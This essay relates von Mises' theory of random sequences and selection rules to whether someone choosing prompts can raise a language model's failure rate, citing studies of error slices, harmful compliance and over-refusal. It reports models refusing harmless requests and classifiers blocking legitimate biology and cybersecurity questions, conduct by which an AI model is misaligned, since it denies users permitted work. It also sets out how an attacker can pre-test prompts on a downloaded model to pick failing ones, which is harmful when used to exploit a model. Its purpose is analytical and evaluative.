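# Von Mises' collective and the impossibility of a gambling system as a test of whether a model's failures can be exploited by choosing prompts

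## A model's failures as a sequence of outcomes

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A prompt is the text that a person or another program sends to the model in one query. It can range from a single line to hundreds of pages of instructions, documents and earlier conversation. Developers test a model by sending it a large batch of prompts and counting the failures, so the failure rate they measure is an average over that batch. If that rate is 1%, can someone who chooses the prompts make the model fail more often?

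A 1% average failure rate doesn't show whether someone could make a model fail more often by choosing its prompts. Choosing prompts may raise one model's failure rate by a factor of thirty, while for another model with the same average, there may be no way of choosing them that people could carry out and that would raise the rate.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model builds its reply out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then samples one, meaning that it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the software should always take the likeliest token, so the same prompt should always produce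 the same reply. Above zero, the draw is random, and an unlucky token early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong.

In practice, a model's replies can vary even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies differed because computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and that order depended on how many requests the server was handling at once. When He fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical. But an ordinary user cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

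A prompt therefore has a probability of failure anywhere from 0 to 1, and a single query reveals very little about it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that one try at one prompt can only show a failure rate of 0 or 1. Many tries at each prompt, with the settings held constant, gave a measured failure rate of about 6.8% at temperature 0.7 and about 7.6% at temperature 1.0.

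### What counts as a failure

A model can fail by giving a wrong answer, by refusing a harmless request (over-refusal), or by complying with a request it should have refused, such as one for help with a weapon. These are separate weaknesses, and a new model may be better on one and worse on another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models covers all three. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. When it had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined less often than its predecessor, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

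*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between their rates of two of these weaknesses, over-refusal and harmful compliance, though 21 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused a harmless request with the words "I cannot create a website that features debatable content." A failure rate of 1% therefore means little unless we know which kind of failure was counted.

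### From queries to 0s and 1s

Take the queries in the order in which they arrive, and write 1 for each failure and 0 for everything else. The result is an outcome sequence, something like 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, … If xₙ stands for the entry at the nth query, the failure rate over the first N queries is the share of 1s:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Recording outcomes as 1s and 0s is an old device in probability theory. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 lecture, the applied mathematician Richard von Mises used it for mortality, marking a 1 for each member of a large group of healthy forty-year-olds who survives the year and a 0 for each who dies. For a model, a 1 marks a bad outcome instead of a good one, but this doesn't affect the argument.

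Deciding which replies to record as a 1 is easy for arithmetic questions, because the right answer is known, but harder for refusals. A simple method is to search replies for stock refusal phrases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared this method with judgements of whether the replies actually refused. Phrase-matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judged rate was 20.9%, because this model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Claude Opus 5, phrase-matching gave too low a rate, 7.0% against a judged 11.5%, because that model's refusals sound conversational.

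The same work distinguishes three places where a refusal can arise: a classifier that screens the request before or while the model responds, the model's own reply, and a filter on the finished text. On one set of difficult harmless prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Opus 5, and the model wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%. An engineer repairing the system needs to know which component stopped the request, but the person who sent the prompt gets no answer in either case, and the outcome sequence has a 1 for both.

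### What an average of 1% can hide

Suppose a model receives 100,000 prompts a day and answers 1,000 of them wrongly. Suppose also that 2,000 of the 100,000 prompts are of a kind that a person can recognise by reading them before the model replies, such as word problems with a fraction in them. The model gets 600 of these 2,000 wrong.

| | Prompts per day | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
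| The recognisable kind | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| All other prompts | 98,000 | 400 | about 0.41% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

The recognisable kind of prompt makes up 2% of the traffic and accounts for 60% of the failures. The failures here are wrong answers, but the arithmetic would be the same for refusals or harmful compliance.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, call such a kind an error slice, a subset of inputs on which a model errs systematically. Their example is a model that does poorly at spotting toxic comments when the comments concern one demographic group. The made-up case above is easier than a real one because the kind is already labelled. With a real model, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out, it is often hard to know beforehand which groups of inputs matter.

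Real models do have failures that bunch like this, and sometimes more tightly. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to make roughly 100,000 versions of each problem. They ran every version several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong. In one template, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, came from versions in which that fraction was 2/7. The model correctly found that there were 84 golf balls, but then computed 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the water term of the ratio was 1, and the model added an unnecessary conversion from cups to teaspoons. These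 are small models, and Kim and colleagues could report only on pairs of model and template with enough failures to count. Still, nothing about 2/7 suggests in advance that it will cause failures, and anyone who has learned that it does can put it into a prompt.

Refusals can bunch too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it attached classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such hand-over. Yet the testing firm Vals AI, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, met refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The two figures do not fit into one table, since the first counts sessions and the second counts test questions. Whether a hand-over is a failure at all is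 also up to the scorer: Vals AI published one set of scores that accepted the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal against Fable 5. But a biologist who had read only the first figure would have been badly misled about what to expect. (Anthropic's later system card puts Fable 5.1's false alarms below those of Fable 5 at launch, while conceding that some harmless uses still get blocked.)

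A failure rate is a property of a model together with a stream of prompts, so changing the stream can change the rate even if the model stays the same. For example, OpenAI built the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

### Exploiting a failure rate and predicting a single outcome

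To exploit a model's failures, in the sense that matters here, is to raise the failure rate by choice of input. In the example, someone who sends the recognisable kind as a share s of all their prompts gets a failure rate of

0.30 × s + 0.0041 × (1 − s)

The failure rate is 1% when s is 2%, as in the ordinary traffic, about 15% when s is one half, and 30% when s is 1. If no finer way of choosing prompts is available, the exploitability gap is the difference between the 30% rate and the 1% average, which is 29 percentage points. A teacher who happens to set only fraction problems gets the same 30% rate as an attacker who chooses them deliberately. A user who knows about the weakness can also avoid fraction problems altogether, which lowers the rate to 0.41%.

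Predicting a single outcome is a different task from choosing prompts, and it is easy to be good at one and useless at the other. Suppose two forecasters must call each of the day's 100,000 outcomes in advance as "failure" or "no failure", and only one knows about the recognisable kind of prompt. The better call is "no failure" on every prompt, even one of the bad kind, because 70% of those succeed. The two forecasters therefore make identical calls, and both are right 99,000 times. Knowing about the kind doesn't increase the number of correct calls, but it lets somebody choosing what to send raise the failure rate by a factor of thirty.

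Nor is 30% necessarily the highest rate a person could reach by choosing prompts. The figure in the table could arise because 600 of the 2,000 prompts always fail and the other 1,400 never do, or because each of the 2,000 fails on 30% of tries through random sampling. One day's counts look the same in both cases. In the first case, a person who learned to tell the 600 from the 1,400 could raise the rate to 100%. In the second, there is nothing further to learn from the prompt, so no selection within the kind will raise the rate above 30%.

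Evidence from a real model lies between these extremes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) give each prompt i its own failure probability pᵢ and treat every try as a draw with that probability. They tested the small model Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 safety-test prompts and counted each unsafe reply as a failure. With five tries per prompt, 7.50% of replies were unsafe, and 771 prompts failed at least once. In a separate run with 150 tries per prompt, the rate was nearly the same, at 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts failed at least once.

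The prompts differ in how likely they are to fail, and many fail only some of the time. If every prompt had the same 7.54% chance of failing on each try, the probability of a given prompt getting through 150 tries without a failure would be less than 1 in 100,000, yet 4,140 prompts did. If every prompt either always failed or never failed, about 430 prompts would account for all the failures, however many times each was tried, but 1,554 prompts failed at least once. The grading was imperfect, since the automatic judge agreed with a human reader on 80% of a sample of 200 replies, and 150 tries give each prompt many chances to be wrongly marked as failing. Such errors might have inflated the 1,554, but they cannot explain why 4,140 prompts had no recorded failures.

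Someone choosing prompts is in much the same position as a gambler at a roulette table, who cannot alter the wheel and can only decide which spins to bet on. In *Grundlagen der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, von Mises (1919) made the failure of every such betting system part of the definition of a random sequence, which he called a collective. If a model's failures were random in a comparable sense, no permitted way of choosing prompts would raise the failure rate above its average, and the 1% failure rate would hold for the attacker and the teacher as well as for the ordinary user.

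## Von Mises' two conditions and the rules he admitted

Von Mises held that probability theory studies events that can be observed repeatedly, such as coin tosses, die throws and deaths in a large population, just as geometry studies space and mechanics studies motion. A collective is an idealised record of a series of such events. His 1919 definition allows any number of possible outcomes, but two are enough to show how it works, so the terms below are 0s and 1s, as in the outcome sequence of a language model.

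### The two conditions

For an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, let s_N be the number of 1s among the first N terms. Bienvenu and Shen (2018), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, state von Mises' definition of a collective for this case as two conditions, one on frequency and one on randomness.

The frequency condition requires the share of 1s, s_N / N, to tend to a limit p as N grows. This means that for any margin, however small, the share stays within that margin of p from some point in the sequence onwards.

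The randomness condition concerns parts of the sequence. Suppose an admissible selection rule picks out infinitely many terms, and call them y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, in their original order. The share of 1s among these terms must tend to the same limit as before:

(y₁ + y₂ + … + y_k) / k → p

The condition applies only to rules that pick infinitely many terms. Von Mises calls the limiting frequency p the probability of a 1 only when the sequence meets both conditions.

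Every real series of tosses is finite, and critics asked why the theory should begin with an infinite one, which nobody can observe. In his 1940 lecture, von Mises answered that every straight line in the world is finite too, yet geometry needs infinite lines because the notion of parallels makes no sense without them.

The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … shows why the frequency condition isn't enough. Exactly half the terms are 1s after any even number of terms, and slightly fewer than half after an odd number, so the share of 1s tends to p = 1/2. But the terms at the even places are all 1s, so their limiting frequency is 1 and the sequence fails the randomness condition. Few people would believe a tossed coin had produced it. A model with this outcome sequence would fail half the time overall, but every time for a user whose queries happened to fall on the even places.

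The randomness condition also justifies multiplying probabilities. Suppose 1s have limiting frequency p in a collective. The first N terms then contain about pN 1s. The rule "take the term after each 1" is admissible, so a share of about p of the terms it picks are also 1s. That makes about p × pN pairs of consecutive 1s, so the limiting frequency of such pairs is p². If a model's outcomes formed a collective with a failure rate of 1%, a pair of consecutive failures would start at about one place in 10,000. Multiplication fails for the alternating sequence, where it gives 1/4 even though two 1s never occur in a row.

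### Which rules are admissible

In 1919 von Mises described an admissible rule in words, as one that chooses places without using the differences between the outcomes. By 1940 he had defined a place selection, his term for a selection rule, as a series of functions, one for each place n. The function for place n takes the earlier outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ₋₁ and returns 1 to keep the nth term or 0 to discard it. It may depend on n and the earlier outcomes, but not on xₙ or anything later.

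To see some rules at work, take a sequence that begins

0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1

| Rule | Places it picks | Terms it finds | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the prime-numbered places | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| Take the term after each 1 | 3, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| At a prime place, take the term if the one before it was 0; at any other place, take it if the one before it was 1; always take the first | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | Yes |
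| Take the terms that are 1 | 2, 3, 5, 9, 10, 12 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | No |

The third rule is von Mises' own example from the lecture. Among these few terms, the shares of 1s under the admissible rules (3/5, 2/5 and 3/7) differ from one another and from the overall 1/2. This breaks neither condition, because both are about limits. The last rule is inadmissible because applying it requires looking at an outcome before deciding whether to select it.

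In the chapter *Roots of Randomness*, the logician Michiel van Lambalgen adds a different kind of rule. A second coin is tossed alongside the first, and the rule selects the nth outcome of the first coin whenever the nth toss of the second shows a 1. No formula generates this choice of places, but it makes no use of the first coin's outcomes, so it counts as admissible in the sense of 1919, provided the two coins have nothing to do with each other. If a string or a magnet links them, the choice can depend on the outcome it is supposed to ignore. Van Lambalgen concludes that admissibility depends on the process that produced the outcomes as well as on the list of chosen places.

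If someone applies one admissible rule and then a second to the terms the first picked, the combined procedure still never uses an outcome to decide whether to select it. The terms that an admissible rule picks from a collective therefore form another collective with the same p. Also, no formula can give the terms of a collective whose p lies strictly between 0 and 1, because a person could use the formula to work out in advance where the 1s fall, select only those places, and get a limiting frequency of 1.

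### The excluded gambling system

A selection rule is a gambling system with a fixed stake and fixed odds. Von Mises' name for the randomness condition was the principle of the excluded gambling system. Church, in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, a paper of 1940, illustrates it with a player who always bets on heads. In the long run, this player gains nothing by betting only on every seventh toss, or only after four tails in a row, compared with betting at random. (Systems that also vary the stake raise a further difficulty, which the French mathematician Jean Ville pressed against von Mises.)

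Von Mises took the principle from experience rather than deriving it from anything more basic. His main evidence was that the many people who had invented systems to beat the casino had lost in the long run. He compared the principle to the first law of thermodynamics, which rules out a machine that produces energy from nothing. Both are general claims, supported by experience, that something can't be done.

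If that is right, nobody can establish by reasoning alone that a particular wheel produces a collective. A person who calculates with probabilities assumes that certain selection rules leave the frequencies unchanged. If the calculated frequency then disagrees with the observed one, the assumption was wrong for that wheel. Gamblers have a long history of trying systems at roulette and failing, but there is no comparable history for the failures of language models. gpt-oss-20b has trouble with the fraction 2/7, so choosing prompts that contain it is already a winning system for betting on that model's failures.

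### If every function is a rule, there are no collectives

The phrase "without making use of the outcomes" is clear enough for a casino, but a mathematical theory needs an exact definition of the rules it covers. If we admit every function that takes the string of outcomes so far and returns 1 (take the next term) or 0 (skip it), only trivial collectives remain.

To prove this, suppose x₁, x₂, x₃, … is a collective with p strictly between 0 and 1. Then it contains infinitely many 1s. Let S be the set of places where they occur. In the example above, S begins 2, 3, 5, 9, 10, 12. Now define a function that returns 1 when the number of the next place belongs to S, and 0 otherwise. This function has the permitted form because it depends only on how many earlier outcomes there have been. It selects the subsequence 1, 1, 1, …, in which the limiting frequency of 1s is 1. The randomness condition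 requires that frequency to be p, which is less than 1, so the sequence wasn't a collective after all. The only collectives left are sequences that consist entirely of 0s, or entirely of 1s, from some place onwards.

The mathematician Erich Kamke made this argument in a report to the German mathematicians' association in the early 1930s, and Maurice Fréchet repeated it at a conference on probability in Geneva in 1937. Fréchet found the point so obvious that he said he could not understand how von Mises could deny it.

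Von Mises did deny it, replying that someone has to look at the outcomes to write down the set S, which his definition forbids. *Roots of Randomness* explains that Kamke and Fréchet thought of all sets of numbers as already existing, so S was as available to a gambler as the set of primes. Von Mises thought a collective comes into being term by term, so there is no S to consult before the coin lands. Van Lambalgen compares Kamke's rule to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that violates the second law of thermodynamics by seeing single molecules and sorting the fast ones from the slow ones. The demon is conceivable, but that doesn't let anyone break the second law in practice.

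This is a fair defence of what von Mises meant, but it doesn't give mathematicians a definition they could use. The function built from S has exactly the same form as the function that picks the primes, so you can't tell from the form which one came from peeking. Erhard Tornier, another critic, concluded that admissible selection was perfectly sensible in practice but that no mathematical definition could ever capture it.

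### Wald's theorem

In 1936 Abraham Wald, a mathematician then working in Vienna, avoided this problem by admitting only a countable family of rules instead of every function. A family is countable if its rules can be set out in a list, even an endless one. Wald proved that for any such family, and any p between 0 and 1, there are sequences that have the limiting frequency p and keep it under every rule in the family. There are as many of these sequences as there are real numbers.

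Wald's proof constructs such a sequence term by term from the listed rules. Bienvenu and Shen give the shorter modern proof, which uses coin tosses.

Suppose a coin that lands 1 with probability p is tossed endlessly, and one rule from the list selects some of the tosses. Whether the rule selects a toss depends only on the results of earlier tosses. Since the tosses are independent, each selected toss still lands 1 with probability p, and the selected tosses behave like an ordinary series of tosses of the same coin. By the strong law of large numbers, the share of 1s in an endless series of such tosses tends to p with probability 1. The sequences in which the share of 1s among the selected tosses tends to some other limit, or to none, therefore have a total probability of 0.

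Each rule on the list has a set of bad sequences, and that set has probability 0. The chance that the coin produces a sequence in at least one of these sets is at most 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0. So with probability 1, the coin produces a sequence that no rule on the list can beat. Adding the rule "take every term" to the list covers the frequency condition too. There must be uncountably many good sequences, because each single sequence has probability 0 and so does any countable collection of them.

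The same reasoning shows why Kamke's argument works. There are too many functions to list, so the argument that a sum of zeros is zero no longer applies. Every sequence with infinitely many 1s has its own rule, which selects the places of its 1s. Each of these rules beats only a set of sequences of probability 0, but together they beat every such sequence.

The probabilist William Feller read the theorem as an explanation of why gambling systems fail. But its proof assumes a coin whose tosses already have fixed, independent probabilities, which is what von Mises wanted to explain in terms of frequencies. For von Mises, the theorem therefore showed only that the idea of a collective contains no contradiction. Only observation could show whether an actual roulette wheel behaves like a collective, and the same is true of a model.

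### Church's computable rules

Wald's theorem works for any list of rules but doesn't specify which rules to list. In 1940, Church proposed that a gambling system must be an algorithm. He reasoned that a system corresponding to a function "known to exist but not given by explicit definition" is useless at the roulette table, and that even an explicit definition doesn't help unless the player can calculate from it whether to bet on the next spin. The same holds for a scientist who wants to predict something.

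A few years earlier, Church and Alan Turing had each given an exact definition of what an algorithm can calculate, and the two definitions turned out to be equivalent. In present-day terms, a rule is computable if some computer program, given the outcomes so far, always finishes and outputs "take" or "skip" for the next one. A sequence is random in Church's sense if it has a limiting frequency p and every infinite subsequence picked by a computable rule has the same limiting frequency.

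Such sequences exist by Wald's theorem, because there are only countably many computable rules. Each program is a finite text, and finite texts in a fixed alphabet can be listed, for instance by length and then alphabetically. Kamke's rule is excluded because no program can compute the set S for a sequence that is random in this sense.

For the same reason, no program can print the sequence itself, except in the trivial cases where p is 0 or 1. Church acknowledged the drawback that simple questions about coin tosses, which look like matters of counting, come to depend on objects that nobody can construct. He suggested that it would be interesting to study a narrower class, the primitive recursive rules, which are roughly those a program can apply using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop begins. A program can list all these rules and, by following Wald's construction,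 print a sequence that none of them beats, but some computable rule outside the class will still beat it.

### Does any class have a special claim?

Von Mises never thought that he needed to settle on one class of selections. He argued that a particular problem involves only the few selections that its solution uses, never "all" of them. His lecture gave the example of two players who group their games into sets of three, where whoever wins at least two games wins the set. The problem is to find how often a player wins sets if that player wins single games with probability p. The solution first splits the sequence into three by taking places 1, 4, 7, …, then 2, 5, 8, …, then 3, 6, 9, …. A few more selections establish that the three parts can be recombined by multiplying probabilities. The answer is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so a player who wins 60% of games wins 64.8% of sets.

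The calculation uses a handful of rules. Von Mises then allowed for any countable set of further rules that someone might want to test on the result, together with every rule obtained by applying two of them in succession. All these rules together still form a countable set, so Wald's theorem provides a definite sequence whose limiting frequencies they all leave unchanged. The whole calculation can be carried out on that sequence without contradiction.

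This answers the charge of inconsistency but not a different objection. *Roots of Randomness* points out that the tosses of a real coin don't depend on which problem someone will use them to solve. Someone could have chosen another problem, with other selections, and the record would have been the same. If probability theory would have worked for that problem too, the record must have been insensitive to those selections, whether or not anyone tried them. The objection is stronger when an adversary chooses the rule, because someone looking for a rule that works has no reason to stick to those the analyst had in mind.

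Church's class, the computable selection rules, is the best known candidate for a natural class, but van Lambalgen argues that it is too narrow. Selecting places by tossing a second coin is as legitimate as selecting the prime-numbered places, but Church's class excludes it because a program doesn't compute the sequence of tosses. Even finding how often two coins both land heads relies on selections of this kind. In van Lambalgen's view, the fundamental requirement is that the process that chooses the places be physically independent of the process that produces the outcomes. However, physical independence doesn't define a precise class of functions.

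Van Lambalgen also allows that the class may be too wide. Church, following Turing, put no limit on the time or memory a calculation may take, but a gambler can't use a rule that needs a thousand years to decide about the next spin. Wald had mentioned a still larger class, every rule definable in some fixed system of symbolic logic, and Church objected that the choice of system would be arbitrary. Church's own choice seems less arbitrary, since different definitions of computability agree. But his definition covers what an algorithm could do in principle, and someone attacking a model has limited time and computing power.

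### Dropping the randomness condition

In *A unified interpretation of probability*, Vervoort (2026) defends von Mises but would avoid the difficulty by giving up the randomness condition. He agrees with von Mises that probabilities are frequencies that settle down when people repeat an experiment under the same conditions, and he treats this settling down as something close to a law of nature. He calls invariance under selection rules "superfluous" for defining randomness. His main evidence is a proof by the philosopher Donald Gillies that the frequency condition alone implies the standard axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933.

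This is reasonable if the aim is only to interpret those axioms. They require, for example, that probabilities are never negative, total 1, and add up for mutually exclusive outcomes. Limiting frequencies meet these requirements in any sequence that has them, including 0, 1, 0, 1, …. But Kolmogorov's axioms don't imply that the probability of two 1s in a row is p². He obtained the multiplication of probabilities from a separate definition of independence. Van Lambalgen's *Roots of Randomness* shows that anyone who reads probabilities as frequencies and also multiplies them for successive tosses has already assumed that some selection rules leave the frequencies unchanged.

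Vervoort still requires unpredictability as well as stable frequencies. Von Mises tried to define unpredictability with his selection rules, so without them the requirement is undefined. That may do no harm in physics, where experimenters want to know a frequency and aren't trying to beat it, but it matters for a model whose users choose which prompts to send.

### Random relative to which rules?

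Keeping the randomness condition means naming a class of rules, and the same sequence can pass with one class and fail with another. A good example comes from the mathematician David Champernowne. Write out all strings of 0s and 1s in order of length, first 0 and 1, then 00, 01, 10 and 11, then 000 and so on, and run them together:

0100011011000…

Half the terms are 1s in the limit, and this remains true if someone picks only the terms that come right after any particular pattern, such as three 1s in a row or 0110. A gambler who watches for such patterns will therefore never gain an edge, but one who knows how the sequence was made can work out every term in advance.

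| Rule class | A sequence that passes | A rule outside the class that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Only "take every term" | 010101… | Take the even places |
| Take the term after a given pattern | Champernowne's sequence | Work out the next term and take it if it is 1 |
| Primitive recursive rules | One that a program can print | Run that program and take the 1s |
| Computable rules | One that no program can print | The list of places where its 1s fall |
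| All functions of the outcomes so far | None with p strictly between 0 and 1 | |

A sequence is therefore a collective only relative to a class of rules, and adding rules to the class can only remove sequences from the list of collectives. If a model's outcome sequence is a collective relative to some class, no rule in that class selects prompts with a failure rate above the average, so the exploitability gap for the class is zero. A rule outside the class may still select only failures.

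## From choosing places in a sequence to choosing prompts

Von Mises' gambler decides when to bet by looking at past outcomes. He has little else to go on at a roulette table, because one spin is much like another until the ball drops. Prompts differ from each other before the model replies, in ways that a list of 0s and 1s doesn't record, and the person sending them can read them or write them from scratch.

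Suppose someone tosses a coin before each query. On heads they send a question the model always gets wrong, and on tails one it always gets right. The outcome sequence is then a record of coin tosses, so with probability 1 it is a collective relative to every computable rule that looks only at past outcomes. But anyone who can read the prompts can pick out the failures without error.

### Pairs of prompts and outcomes

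The repair is to keep each prompt beside its outcome. Write uₙ for the nth prompt and xₙ for its outcome, with 1 for a failure as before. The record becomes a sequence of pairs:

(u₁, x₁), (u₂, x₂), (u₃, x₃), …

A selection rule now receives all the earlier pairs and the new prompt uₙ, and returns 1 to take the nth query or 0 to skip it. It never receives xₙ. Von Mises' own rules are the ones that ignore the prompts. A prompt filter uses the new prompt, and the simplest filters, such as "take the query if the prompt has a fraction in it", use only that. A rule can also use both the new prompt and the earlier pairs, for example by taking a fraction problem only if the model got the previous fraction problem wrong.

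Both of von Mises' conditions apply here, with p now the limiting share of failures and the rules now choosing among queries. Wald's argument also applies. If a coin that lands on failure with probability p decides every outcome regardless of the prompt, then for any countable list of rules, with probability 1, no rule on the list selects queries whose limiting share of failures differs from p.

The ban on using xₙ is harder to apply here than at the casino. Someone with a copy of the model can run it on uₙ, grade the reply, and choose the query only if the copy fails. This rule uses only the prompt. But if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, as it did in Horace He's experiment once he had fixed the order of addition, the rule in effect uses the outcome. The same is true of van Lambalgen's second coin when a string ties it to the first. Excluding this rule from the class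 is reasonable if the developer keeps the model on private servers, but an attacker can use it if anyone can download the model.

Selecting prompts from traffic also differs from writing new ones. In the example of the 100,000 daily prompts, the model's 30% error rate on fraction problems applies to the problems ordinary users write. A teacher who writes harder ones may see a higher rate. If an attacker invents a prompt that no ordinary user sends, no filter can select it from the traffic, so von Mises' second condition doesn't constrain how often the model fails on it.

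### Examining the terms in any order

Von Mises' gambler also has to take the spins in the order they come. Kolmogorov suggested dropping this restriction (in a footnote, according to Bienvenu and Shen), and Donald Loveland independently proposed the same thing. *Independence Properties of Algorithmically Random Sequences* (Kautz, 1995) explains the idea with a row of face-down cards, each with a 0 or a 1 on its face. A Kolmogorov–Loveland rule consists of two programs that both work from the cards turned so far. One program names the next card to turn, which can be anywhere in the row. The other decides, before the player turns that card, whether it counts as part of the selection or the player only looks at it. The player can't turn the same card twice. If the first program always names the next card in the row, the rule is one of Church's.

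Looking ahead can give a player a large advantage. Suppose a sequence consists of blocks of fair coin tosses, with 11 tosses in the first block, 101 in the second, 1,001 in the third and so on. Before each block comes one extra term, which is 1 if the block has more 1s than 0s and 0 otherwise. A gambler who goes from left to right learns from the extra term whether the coming block has more 1s or more 0s, but this helps less as the blocks get longer. In a block of 101 tosses, an extra term of 1 raises the chance of a 1 at a given place from 50% to about 54%, and in a block of 10,001 to about 50.4%. (A block that is still nearly tied close to its end offers a better bet, but with blocks growing this fast there will be only finitely many of those.) So with probability 1, no computable rule that goes through the terms in order has a lasting advantage. A player who can turn the cards in any order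 can count the 1s in each block first and select the extra term only when 1s are in the majority, so that every selected term is a 1.

This is much closer to a prompter's position. The cards that a player turns without counting correspond to trial queries. Someone who suspects that gpt-oss-20b has trouble with the juggler problem can try a few hundred versions of it, notice that the fraction 2/7 keeps going wrong, and only then send the prompts that matter. The prompter even has an advantage over the card player, who sees only the backs of the cards, because the prompts are there to read. (A prompter can also resend a prompt and get a fresh reply. To allow for that, the row would need a separate card for every try.)

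Kautz's main theorem is about sequences that are algorithmically random, which roughly means that they pass every statistical test a program could carry out. If a player selects terms from such a sequence using any of a large family of these any-order rules, the terms left out are still random to someone who knows all the selected ones. If a model's failures were like this, a person who recorded the outcomes of a million selected prompts would be no better at guessing the outcomes of the others. The failures of gpt-oss-20b are not like this, since one can learn a good deal about the rest from a few hundred trials with one template.

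The average failure rate has to come from an actual stream of prompts, even if the attacker can use prompts from outside it. A sequence with a card for every possible prompt would include the ones an attacker invents, but almost all the prompts in it would be gibberish, and the failure rate along it would have little to do with the 1% that ordinary users see.

### Selecting is conditioning

When a filter leaves the failure rate unchanged, failure is statistically independent of whatever the filter looks for. Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, prove this equivalence in von Mises' terms. They believe they are the first to apply his idea of randomness to machine learning, although Joel Ratsaby had already studied the mistakes of learning programs in a similar way.

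One simplification of von Mises' rules fixes the selected places in advance, so a rule can't depend on earlier outcomes. This suits a filter that reads only the current prompt, because the queries it selects are fixed once the stream of prompts is given.

The proof is short. Suppose a filter keeps a share q of all queries in the long run. The share of queries that the filter keeps and the model also fails is then

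(failure rate among the kept queries) × q

If the filter leaves the failure rate at p, this product is p × q. Failing and being kept are then independent by the textbook definition, since they happen together with a frequency equal to the product of their separate frequencies. Conversely, if they happen together with frequency p × q, dividing by q gives a failure rate of p among the kept queries. In Derr and Williamson's phrase, "selecting with respect to" is "conditioning on".

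If wrong answers in the running example were independent of fractions, 2% × 1% = 0.02% of the traffic would be wrongly answered fraction problems, or 20 prompts a day instead of 600. A model's wrong answers therefore form a collective relative to a set of prompt filters exactly when they are independent of every feature those filters can express.

This kind of independence differs from the one that statisticians usually assume, which is that the data points are independent of each other and all follow the same distribution. Derr and Williamson illustrate the difference with a colony of penguins, some of which have flu. Flu is random relative to sex, in von Mises' sense, if it is as common among the penguins of each sex as in the whole colony. The usual assumption is instead that knowing whether one penguin has flu doesn't help predict whether another does. A model can satisfy the usual assumption,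 with every query drawn independently from the same traffic and no connection between one failure and the next, and still get 30% of the fraction problems wrong.

The equivalence holds only if the share of queries that the filter keeps converges to a limit. The step from independence back to an unchanged failure rate also requires that limit to be above zero. Suppose some odd string of characters makes the model fail every time, and it appears only in queries number 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The share of queries that contain the string tends to zero, and so does the share that contain it and fail. Since p × 0 is also 0, the definition of independence is satisfied, even though a filter for the string selects only failures. The sequence still violates von Mises' condition, because the filter selects infinitely many queries. The second requirement matters in practice because the prompts an attacker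 most wants are likely to be ones that ordinary users rarely send.

A model's failures can also be independent of each of several features but depend on a combination of them. Suppose half of all prompts are long and half are in French, with the two features unrelated, and the rest are short or in English. The model fails on 2% of the long French prompts and 2% of the short English ones, and never on the others. The failure rate is then 1% for long, short, French and English prompts alike, but selecting long French prompts doubles it. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, found a similar pattern in real data. The errors of a model that predicts the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin varied much more when they looked at age and race together than when they looked at either separately. A class of filters should therefore include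 combinations of features. Von Mises similarly allowed any two of his rules to be applied in succession.

### Mathematics can't choose the filters

Derr and Williamson are mainly interested in fairness. Their sequence is a list of a program's predictions about people, and their selection rules pick out groups, such as women or people over sixty. By one common criterion, predictions are fair to a group if positive predictions are as frequent in the group as in the whole population. This is the same condition as randomness relative to the group. They conclude that choosing a class of rules is as contestable as choosing which groups are owed fair treatment.

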